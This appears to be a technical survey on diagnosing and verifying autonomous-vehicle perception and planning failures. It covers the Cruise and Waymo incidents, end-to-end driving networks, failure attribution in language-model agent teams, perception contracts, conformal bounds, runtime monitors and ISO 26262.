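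The timing also helps to clear the taxi's remote supervisors. The taxi began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and they connected only when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian would have avoided the dragging. This shifts attention to whoever allowed the car to move without that confirmation. Exponent's published analysis doesn't show who that was or what evidence they had, because it excludes Cruise's overall safety systems and culture.

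Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out in that day's meetings with regulators. They had planned to rely on a video to show it, but connection problems probably disrupted the video in several meetings.

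The firm's report is good evidence about what Cruise disclosed, but the firm did not assess the safety of Cruise's cars or interview the regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) observes that the firm represented both GM and Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The published record therefore supports conclusions about Cruise's conduct after the crash, but GM's part in it remains largely unknown.

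### Waymo and school buses, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Waymo driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled the software to correct this. In one incident, a car's software prompted a remote assistant to say whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

A correct answer would probably have kept the car waiting, so the assistant's mistake was a cause, though not necessarily the only one. The design allowed a single human answer to release the car, even though a person looking at a video feed can make mistakes, just as a detector can. If the software and the assistant disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped until a further check resolved the disagreement. To divide responsibility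 between the assistant and the company, an investigator would need to know what the assistant could see, how much time and training they had, and how often such answers were wrong.

The incident also doesn't explain the cases in which cars passed buses without asking anyone. For those, an investigator would need the perception output and the planned path to tell whether the software failed to detect the bus and its signals or detected them and drove on anyway.

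To judge whether the recall worked, an investigator would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, as well as how often they passed one. Suppose they passed 20 buses in 10,000 encounters before the recall and three in 1,000 afterwards. The number of incidents fell by 85%, but the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. Three incidents are too few to show that the software got worse, because they are compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

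To show with 95% confidence that the rate of illegal passes had at least halved, to 0.1% or less, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with school buses without an illegal pass. It would also have to count and separately report the encounters in which a remote assistant intervened, because better answers from the assistants could otherwise make the software appear to have improved. Reports would fall during the summer holidays even if the software had not improved, because few school buses are on the road.

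## Systems without a fixed interface between stages

An investigator needs to see what perception passed to planning to tell whether a car failed to detect a stopped school bus or detected it and drove on. Many newer driving systems have no readable output at that point, because their designers train perception, prediction and planning together, and the parts pass on learned features, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training. Nobody can write down the correct numbers for a given street, so engineers can't give the planner ideal features in place of the real ones, and they have no standard for judging whether the features are wrong. Passing free text between stages causes a similar problem, because many different sentences can describe the same street correctly.

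### Kinds of end-to-end system

A pure end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that turned a tiny camera image and a coarse laser scan into a steering direction through one layer of 29 units. Today's networks are far larger, and some have a recognisable boundary inside. In *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026), the planner rates candidate paths using only the car's own state and a learned memory of the scene. An engineer can locate this memory, which holds everything the planner receives about the street, but can't read its contents.

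Other networks also produce readable intermediate outputs. UniAD and VAD, both from 2023, output detected objects and predicted paths as well as a plan. Small networks called heads decode the features into boxes and map lines, often as a side branch. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a design in which the planner receives features, while the decoded objects and map supervise the plan during training. *Perception in Plan* (2025) couples the stages more tightly by using candidate paths to determine which regions perception examines at each step, so a tester can't meaningfully run perception without planning.

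Vision-language-action models write out their reasoning in words before they produce a path. Hybrids combine a learned driver with separately built programs. One such program may check each planned path against a set of rules, such as the safe-distance rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and brake if the path breaks them.

### Joint training or separate modules

The main argument for joint training is that a fixed interface discards information. An object list contains a pedestrian's position, speed and class, but not that she is looking at her phone. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) count this loss among the fundamental limitations of pipelines, but they also find a gap in methods for verifying the systems that would replace pipelines.

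Jointly trained parts can also compensate for one another's errors. Training adjusts the whole network to improve the final path, so the planner learns from the perception errors it will actually receive. When stages are trained separately, improving one can make another worse. For example, a more accurate distance estimator lowered the precision of the car detector that Wu and colleagues trained on its output. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study from Westlake University and the carmaker Li Auto, already calls end-to-end planning the de facto standard.

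Modules are easier to debug, and, as Kapse explains, engineers can also test each one alone and replace it without rebuilding the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on this separation when they propose to check sensing on recorded drives. In a jointly trained network, one round of retraining can change every part, so old test results for perception may no longer apply, even if the engineers only wanted to improve planning.

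Benchmarks show fast progress but don't settle the dispute. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares learned systems on the latest version of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. UniAD completed 19% of them without an infraction, SimLingo (2025) completed 70%, and the paper's own system, also called AgentMoT, completed 83%. The comparison includes no conventional pipeline.

A more informative test compares AgentMoT with the jointly trained network it builds on. AgentMoT adds separately built driving skills, such as passing an obstruction or yielding to an ambulance, and a language model that chooses among them. On the benchmark's previous version, the network alone succeeded on 162 of 220 routes, and the full system succeeded on 188. On the ten routes that test giving way, successes rose from four to nine. Ten routes is a small sample, but the result suggests that some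 behaviour is easier to build separately than to learn jointly.

### Whether the planner uses the readable output

If a detection head misses a pedestrian and the car hits her, the missed detection may not have caused the collision. The planner receives the features, not the head's output, and the features may have contained enough information to avoid her. The head can also draw a perfect box around a pedestrian whom the plan does not take into account. If h stands for the features, d(h) for the decoded objects and π(h) for the plan, then replacing d(h) with the true objects leaves π(h) unchanged. The substitution test that works on Apollo would therefore never attribute a collision to perception here, however bad the features were.

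The engineer has to change h itself:

1. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity such as another car's future position from h.
2. Find a moment when the probe's answer is wrong, and change h just enough to make it right.
3. Run the rest of the network on the changed features and compare the new plan with the old one.
4. Repeat with a random change of the same size, since any disturbance may alter the plan.

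A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the third step tests whether the planner uses it. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, intervened in this way on driving networks that receive object data instead of camera images. Their probes predicted which of 64 squares each car would occupy one to four seconds later. Correcting a wrong prediction often moved the plan to a safer path, so the internal prediction affected the plan. But they also used a probe to read the plan from the features, so they measured an improvement in the decoded plan, not a reduction in crashes.

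The same study found that in near-collisions, the features often contained no good prediction of the dangerous car until it was too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other cars at random, although an emptier road should be easier.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removed road users one at a time and measured each one's influence by how far the plan changed. The average influence was 0.041 for 64 road users who mattered to the car's safety and 0.056 for 150 whom the audit flagged as irrelevant. A planner like this can base its decision on the wrong road user even when it receives completely accurate information about the scene.

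Written reasoning needs the same kind of test. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that four models had written and let each model produce a new path from the edited version. One edit turned a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the way was clear. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

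effect of the meaning = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after the paraphrase)

The effect was small compared with that of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme change. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) provides similar evidence without relying on that comparison. It inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, prescribing emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, and the model produced nearly identical paths whenever it had camera images or the car's recent motion. After a crash, a logged sentence such as "the road is clear" is therefore weak evidence about the cause, unless tests on that model have shown that changing the words changes the path.

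### Systems that sort their own failures

HINT uses language models to diagnose Apollo's separate modules. CorrectAD and AgentMoT diagnose end-to-end networks in a similar way, then use the diagnosis to repair them.

To build CorrectAD, Ma and colleagues began with experts' explanations of past failures, which a program grouped into categories of cause. When a planned path would hit something, CorrectAD draws the detected objects, predicted paths and plan onto the video, and a vision-language model chooses a category and describes the cause. The system then generates training videos of similar scenes and retrains the network. This corrected 62.5% of the failures on nuScenes and 49.8% on an in-house dataset. On nuScenes, the average collision rate fell from 0.31% to 0.19% for UniAD, but only from 0.22% to 0.20% for VAD.

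The diagnosis helped to choose the videos, since UniAD's collision rate stayed at 0.31% when the researchers generated videos without it. But a label such as "night rain" leads to useful videos whichever part of the network failed, so this result doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's diagnosis and the model's both include a slippery road as a cause. On nuScenes, though, a failure means that the planned path comes too close to someone in a recording. The car never drove that path, so its tyres can't have slipped. CorrectAD counts only collisions as failures, not lane departures or broken traffic rules.

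AgentMoT has more places where a fault could occur. A small router network chooses among three pathways: a direct one, one that adds language reasoning, and one that also predicts the future scene. A language model decides whether to hand control to a skill. After a failed training drive, GPT reviews the log and assigns the failure to the generated driving path, the choice of pathway, the language model's decision or the execution of a skill. It separately records events caused by the scenario. If a skill was at fault, a coding agent changes the code and the researchers review the change. Huang and colleagues do not report how often GPT assigned failures correctly.

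They could check one of the categories by substituting another pathway, because the choice of pathway is a fixed interface inside a learned system. To train the router, they already generate and score a plan from each of the three pathways at the same recorded moment. If another pathway's plan scores clearly better than the chosen one, the choice was an error. Sometimes no better choice would be available. At least one pathway had failed on 61 of the training routes, and all three had failed at least once on 32 of those.

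### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or running code. Agents in a team pass one another free text, so their failures raise the same problem as failures in systems whose stages pass learned features. Researchers have built benchmarks for diagnosing failures in these teams.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. For each failure, a model reads the log and names the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is counterfactual, but nobody reran the teams to apply it. Three experts chose the answers by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15%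 to 30% of their first answers and discussed these until they agreed.

The best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. Choosing a step at random would be right about 12% of the time. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one of the original methods, run with three language models, found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%. Some of the remaining errors may be in the reference answers. For a similar benchmark, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives the annotators' initial agreement on the step as 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That benchmark records both what each agent received and what it wrote, and *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from such full records.

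Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, does not rely on the experts' judgement. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But inserted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word classifier that read each step in isolation. In one agent system, it found all 311 inserted errors, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found 58.8%. The agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error. Small language models trained on these answers scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

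Their results on another benchmark, AFTraj, separate inserted errors from natural ones:

| Method | 108 inserted errors | 55 natural failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier on a model's internal features | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The top performer overall ranks first because of its results on inserted errors, and it does much worse on natural failures. The difference may partly reflect the type of task, since all the coding failures were inserted. Still, a team should be wary of any diagnostic tool, including tools for driving logs, that has been shown to work only on inserted faults.

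Some failures may have no decisive step for even a perfect judge to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing. They also found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, is right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined.

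Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair. A model reads a failed run in a simulated shop's back office, picks one step and proposes a different action. The program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue five times. It also repeats the original action five times as a control:

causal repair = (success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)

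The control is necessary because agents sometimes recover without any correction. Those restarted at a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63) on 62 failures that recurred reliably. No difference between models was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where runs went wrong, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

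This method needs only a test of success and a state that the program can restore, not a defined correct output, so it suits learned systems in a simulator. But as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, a successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action was the original mistake, because a good later action can make up for an earlier error.

### What a team can still validate

The behaviour of the whole system can still be tested, but this takes a very large amount of driving. Without separate stages, the team can't divide the error budget, so the system has to meet the full target directly. By the rule of three, demonstrating the target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour requires 20 million hours without a severe accident. Benchmarks are far too small for this. Even a perfect result on Bench2Drive's 220 routes would show only that the system fails on at most 1.4% of such routes.

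A readable output is worth testing if interventions show that the plan depends on it. The team can then measure the output's misses and position errors as it would for an ordinary perception module. The team should also report how often the interventions changed the plan as expected, separately for conditions such as night and rain, because the planner may use the information in some conditions and ignore it in others, and it has to repeat the interventions after each retraining.

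An independent checker restores a fixed interface. It receives a planned path and its own list of objects, and either accepts the path or makes the car brake. The key measure is the share of dangerous paths it accepts. Suppose the learned driver proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of these. The checker would then accept a dangerous path once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, the team could demonstrate the one-in-1,000 rate if the checker rejected all 3,000 independent dangerous paths in a test, provided they resemble those the driver would propose on the road.

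A checker that uses the driver's own features will probably miss the same pedestrians the driver misses, so it needs separate sensors or at least separately trained perception. The team must also count how often the checker rejects safe paths. A good record at explaining failures is not enough to qualify a model as a checker. In tests by Canale and Soulis, GPT-6.1 Sol achieved a causal repair of 45.2 points when it diagnosed failed runs afterwards, but only 30.6 when it had to step in during the same runs.

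## Deriving a system guarantee from a bound on perception error

Test driving alone would take millions of hours to show that a car meets its safety target. If perception passes the planner a readable output, engineers can replace part of that driving with a proof. They prove that the rest of the system stays safe as long as the perception error is within some bound, then show by testing or another proof that the error stays within it. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because engineers guarantee a property of each component's output on the assumption that its input meets a condition.

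The proof covers the parts engineers can describe with equations, such as the controller and the car's motion, and testing covers the learned part. After retraining a detector, the team has to test it against the bound again but can keep the proof.

### A car that keeps its lane

Suppose a car has 0.75 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and let d be its distance from the lane centre. Once a second, perception reports this distance with an error e, and the controller moves the car back by a fifth of the reported value. Wind can push the car up to 0.05 metres sideways in that second. The new distance is

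d′ = d − 0.2 × (d + e) + w = 0.8d − 0.2e + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05

If the perception error never exceeds b metres, a car that starts within 0.75 metres of the centre is within 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2b + 0.05 = 0.65 + 0.2b metres of it one second later. This distance is at most 0.75 metres if b is at most 0.5. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the car stays in its lane as long as the perception error stays within 0.5 metres.

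The argument doesn't require errors to be independent. The car would stay in its lane even if perception were wrong by half a metre in the same direction every time. The permitted error can also depend on where the car is. At the lane centre, a single error of 3.5 metres would do no harm, because it would move the car 0.7 metres and the wind would add at most 0.05 metres.

### The two conditions of a perception contract

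Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a general form of this argument. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. Let h(x, c) be the output of perception in state x under conditions c, such as fog, let g be the controller, and let f be the car's motion. R is a set of safe states that the car should never leave. The contract has to meet two conditions:

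- **Conformance:** h(x, c) is in M(x), for every x in R and all the conditions c that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every output y in M(x).

In the lane example, R contains every distance up to 0.75 metres, and M(d) runs from d − 0.5 to d + 0.5. The calculation above proves correctness but not conformance, which depends on the cameras, the network and the weather. Widening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. If no contract meets both conditions, the team has to improve either perception or the controller.

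Miao and colleagues describe an earlier lane-keeping contract for which researchers proved correctness by analysing the program but could only test conformance on data. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter for controllers that use a neural network to estimate the system's state. The filter assumes a maximum error for each quantity, and it depends on data in the same way because engineers determine these limits by calibration after training.

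*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of landing aircraft by camera, estimates from random samples how often real perception conforms, since it is unlikely to do so perfectly. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent samples give 95% confidence that the true conformance rate is no more than one percentage point below the measured one. Reducing that margin to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million samples.

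### Correcting perception that breaks its contract

On the road the car doesn't know its true state x, so it can't look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. From the output y, they find every state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states that is also in R. If perception reports 0.3 metres in the lane example, the true distance is between −0.2 and 0.8 metres, so the controller steers as if it were 0.75. This keeps the car safe if an action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in all the others. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned contracts of this reversed kind for control.

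Miao and colleagues obtained the set from a Bayesian neural network instead of calculating it from a proven contract. The network gives a range of answers rather than one, and they trained it on about 5,000 pairs of perception outputs and true states. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to follow another without leaving its lane. Two published networks handled perception: YOLOv8 detected the car in front, and LaneNet detected the lane. The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

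The car finished all 54 drives safely with the true state as input, but only nine with the two networks, all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe too. Those 33 drives took on average 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception, so the improvement did not come from driving very slowly.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the learned set, so conformance failed and the guarantee no longer applied. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. All three controllers used the same perception, but nine of the 12 failures happened with one controller and none with another. The controller evidently matters too, perhaps because it steers the car into states where the learned set is less accurate.

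### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Suppose a team records the largest perception error in each of 99 drives and sorts the 99 values. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at least 95%. In general, for N recorded errors and a permitted probability α of exceeding the bound:

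bound = the k-th smallest error, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The N + 1 errors must be exchangeable, which means that every order of their values is equally likely, but they can follow any distribution. Successive frames of one drive are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive, so the team should count drives, not frames, toward N.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 99 drives, the true probability that its particular bound holds could easily be 93% or 97%.

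Since k can't be larger than N, the team needs at least 1/α − 1 drives. That is 19 drives for 95%, 999 for 99.9%, and about ten million for a bound that fails once in ten million drives. Conformal prediction therefore still needs huge amounts of data when failures are rare.

A bound that holds at each moment may also fail over a whole drive. If it holds with 95% probability at each of 90 time steps, and the errors are independent, it holds throughout the drive only 1% of the time. The team can restore 95% by dividing α by 90 and applying the union bound. This requires at least 1,799 drives, and with exactly that many, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded.

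### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, tighten such bounds by using the fact that perception is worse in some places than in others:

1. Record many drives, with the true state and the perception output at each step.
2. Divide the possible states into regions. A search program looks for dividing lines that keep the bounds small where the car spends most of its time and early in the drive, because early uncertainty grows.
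3. For each region, take the largest error of each drive there and calculate a conformal bound. The regions share a total α of 5%, so all the bounds hold together on at least 95% of drives.
4. Starting from every permitted starting position, calculate for each step a set that contains every state the car could reach with errors inside the bounds. This is reachability analysis. If none of these sets touches a wall, the car avoids the walls on at least 95% of drives.

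In the lane example, a car that starts within 0.10 metres of the centre could be up to 0.23 metres away after one second and 0.33 after two.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Here, a network estimates the car's position from blurred pictures. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares their method with an earlier one that uses a bound for each time step; smaller sets mean a tighter guarantee.

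| System and type of bound | Total size of the sets | Test drives within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, by time step | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, nine regions | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, by time step | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

The sets for Mountain Car shrank by about a fifth, but those for the racing car hardly changed. The proven clearance between the racing car and the wall rose from 19.8 to 21.0 centimetres. Much of the computing time went into following separate branches, because the controller always steers fully left or fully right. Merging similar branches, with a limit of 50 at each step, cut the time to 74 hours, and the proven clearance was still 19.9 centimetres.

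Even so, the racing result covers five seconds of driving around one corner, and its bounds may fail on one drive in 20. An hour contains 720 such drives. To keep failures of the bound below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the team would need about seven billion calibration drives, or ten million hours. A failure of the bound doesn't always cause a crash, so the permitted rate could be higher, but the team would have to justify it.

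### When calibration data differ from operation

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration drives resemble those in service. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car pictures in a way that was absent from the network's training data, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives. Their results show that the method can handle a poor network, but they did not test whether it can handle conditions that change after calibration.

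If perception is worse in the dark and the car drives at night more often than it did during calibration, the bound will fail more often than intended, just as a miss rate measured mostly by day underestimates the miss rate at night. Calibrating day and night separately would correct this, provided the team knows that darkness matters.

A new controller can have the same effect, because it takes the car through different states. Geng and colleagues collected all their drives with the controller they were verifying, so a team that changes the controller has to recalibrate even if perception stays the same. The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are right, and those for the racing car leave out tyre slip.

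### Combining tests, proofs and assumptions

A guarantee for a whole vehicle depends on several components, and the evidence for them comes in different forms. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines them. Each component has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and a run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The evidence can be a set of simulated runs, a proof checked by the program Lean, or a figure that the user assumes, such as a manufacturer's specification. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, then by the union bound both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1.

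Their main example is an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three measurements. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so when both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera measures. Both guarantees applied in 35% of the simulated cases, so all the testing could go into the remaining 65%.

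After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee a safe distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when it tested all the conditions. In another study, a drone flew along a wall in wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the cases, and the guarantee rose from 99.61% to 99.81%.

The drone's improvement is about what twice as many tests would give, but extra testing does not explain the braking result. Skipping 35% of the cases allows only about one and a half times as many tests of the rest, yet Vin and colleagues report that 15 minutes of testing with the sensor guarantees did better than eight hours without them. Testing every case probably produced some failures in conditions the guarantees cover, and the combined argument excludes those failures by assumption. If so, most of the extra three percentage points are only as reliable as the sensor makers' figures.

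Vin and colleagues also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which would be wrong if, for instance, both sensor makers had tested only in a mild climate. The guarantees apply to simplified, simulated systems over runs of limited length. The proofs may become quicker to write. Those for the braking system took significant time to write by hand, while an AI coding agent wrote those for the drone in a few minutes, and Lean checks human-written and AI-written proofs in the same way.

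### Stating the requirement precisely

A proof is useful only if it proves the right requirement. FRET, a NASA tool, turns requirements written in restricted English into logical formulas. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) extended FRET to handle probabilities and tried it on 21 requirements from the aerospace company RTX for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. The aircraft's perception system combines conventional sensors with learned ones. Detectors can flag unfamiliar inputs to the learned sensors, and a selection component merges all the estimates into one.

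One requirement is that whenever there is an obstacle on the runway during take-off, the system must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. If the requirement were instead "with probability above 0.99, if there is an obstacle, the system detects it", a system that never detects anything would meet it as long as obstacles appear on fewer than 1% of take-offs. FRET therefore places the probability after the condition.

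The tool could express all 21 requirements, and the researchers spent about 30 hours with RTX checking that the formulas had the intended meaning. Mistakes can still get through, as in one requirement whose published English version asks for a probability "greater than 0.99%" while its formula requires more than 0.9999. RTX used the formulas to check a probabilistic model of the aircraft's system, and the result is reliable only if the detection rates that engineers put into the model are accurate.

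### Proofs about the network itself

Proving conformance would be better than estimating it from samples. Verification programs can prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given range, but someone has to define that range in terms of pixels. Typically, the program tries to prove that the network's output stays the same for every slight change to the pixels of one picture, so a proof for a picture of one pedestrian doesn't cover a picture of another pedestrian carrying an umbrella.

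*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for these programs. The table lists some of its vision tasks to show the size of the problems that researchers set. The total time limit for each row was about six hours.

| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
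| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image generator joined to a second network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 |

The competition also includes an object detector from the YOLO family, the kind that Miao and colleagues used. This version is much smaller than the original and works on images of 52 by 52 pixels, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A car's camera typically produces images of over a million pixels. The property to prove is also weak, since it requires only that the detector still finds the object with one box.

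The programs are improving quickly. Over two months, an AI coding agent did most of the work on the one that came second in 2026. But even with a faster program, someone would still have to describe a street in pixels.

The generator in the last row of the table may offer a way around this problem. It draws a camera image of a car ahead from five numbers, one of which is the car's distance, so a proof can cover a range of distances instead of a range of pixel values. The proof then holds only for images the generator can draw, and Geng and colleagues point out that it is still doubtful whether such generators can stand in for the real environment.

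### The true state of an open road

A contract also requires a definition of the true state. In the lane example, the true state is a single number that a simulator provides exactly. On a city street, it includes every road user who could matter, and how many there are changes from moment to moment.

A limit on position error doesn't apply to pedestrians that perception misses, because they have no reported position. The contract therefore needs a separate requirement that lists which objects perception must report and within what distance. Someone then has to decide whether a person sitting in a parked car or a child behind a hedge counts as a pedestrian.

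Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the conditions, such as fog and lighting, that affect perception most. The contract does not cover any condition the experts overlook. The proof of correctness also needs assumptions about other road users. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from the car in front only if there is a limit to how hard the car in front can brake.

### Monitors that check perception on the road

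Because perception can violate its contract, some designs add a monitor, a simpler program that checks perception's output while the car is driving. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues at Intel, 2021) combines two checks. The lidar check divides the ground into square cells, marks those that contain lidar points, and compares them with the locations of the objects perception reports. The motion check predicts each object's next position from its earlier position and speed, and raises an alarm if the object jumps or accelerates impossibly fast.

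The researchers added errors to the simulator's true list of objects and recorded how large an error had to be before the monitor detected it reliably:

| Error | Lidar check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position error | 0.7 m (0.4 m with smaller cells) | Not detected |
| Brief position error | About the same | 0.4 m |
| Constant speed error | Not detected | 6 m/s |
| Brief speed error | Not detected | 2 m/s |

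Buerkle and colleagues consider position errors of about 1 metre or speed errors of about 3 m/s large enough to be dangerous. The monitor detects errors of this size, except for constant speed errors between 3 and 6 m/s. An error of 3 m/s can make a walking pedestrian seem to stand still. At ten updates a second, it shifts the pedestrian's predicted position by only 30 centimetres per update, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Comparing positions over a longer interval would help, but would delay the alarm.

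The lidar check is also less reliable when perception places an object too close to the car. This error is usually less dangerous because it makes the car more cautious. Together, the two checks took about 30 milliseconds on a type of processor that can be certified for safety functions.

In tests with added noise, the motion check raised false alarms at a rate of up to 0.5%. If that rate applies to every object in every frame, a car tracking 30 objects at ten frames per second could get up to 1.5 false alarms a second. The planner would therefore have to respond mildly to each alarm, for example by assuming the worst plausible speed for only the flagged object.

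At a simulated junction, the lidar check detected only about 90% of the position errors, because the simulator's list included objects that other vehicles hid from the lidar. Buerkle and colleagues expect a higher figure with real perception, which wouldn't report those hidden objects. That increase would not improve safety, because a pedestrian whom the lidar can't detect would be missing from both the list and the monitor's cells, and the monitor would raise no alarm.

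Suppose perception breaks its contract in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor detects 90% of these violations, which leaves one undetected violation in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose half of the violations happen in fog that also blinds the monitor's lidar. The monitor then detects only 45% of all violations, which leaves 5.5 undetected violations in 10,000 encounters. Better software could raise the detection rate to at most 50%, because the lidar data contain no trace of the violations in fog.

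## Certifying a perception module: standards and safety cases

Certification is a formal judgement of whether the proofs, tests and monitors for a vehicle together establish that it is acceptably safe. A person or body with recognised authority examines the evidence and confirms in writing that a product meets stated requirements.

Who certifies a system depends on the product and the country. Europe and Japan use type approval for cars, which means a government authority must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate afterwards and order a recall. American and European aviation authorities approve each aircraft design in advance. A manufacturer can also hire an independent assessor to examine its evidence, but the assessor's certificate has legal force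 only if a law provides for it.

The ISO documents on vehicle safety are technical standards rather than laws, so a company has to follow them only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. Many carmakers require their suppliers to follow them.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability is how easily the driver could prevent harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and a higher level requires more rigorous development. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C3 gets D, and one step down on any of the three scales gives C. The lowest-rated hazards get QM (quality management), for which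 ordinary quality control is enough.

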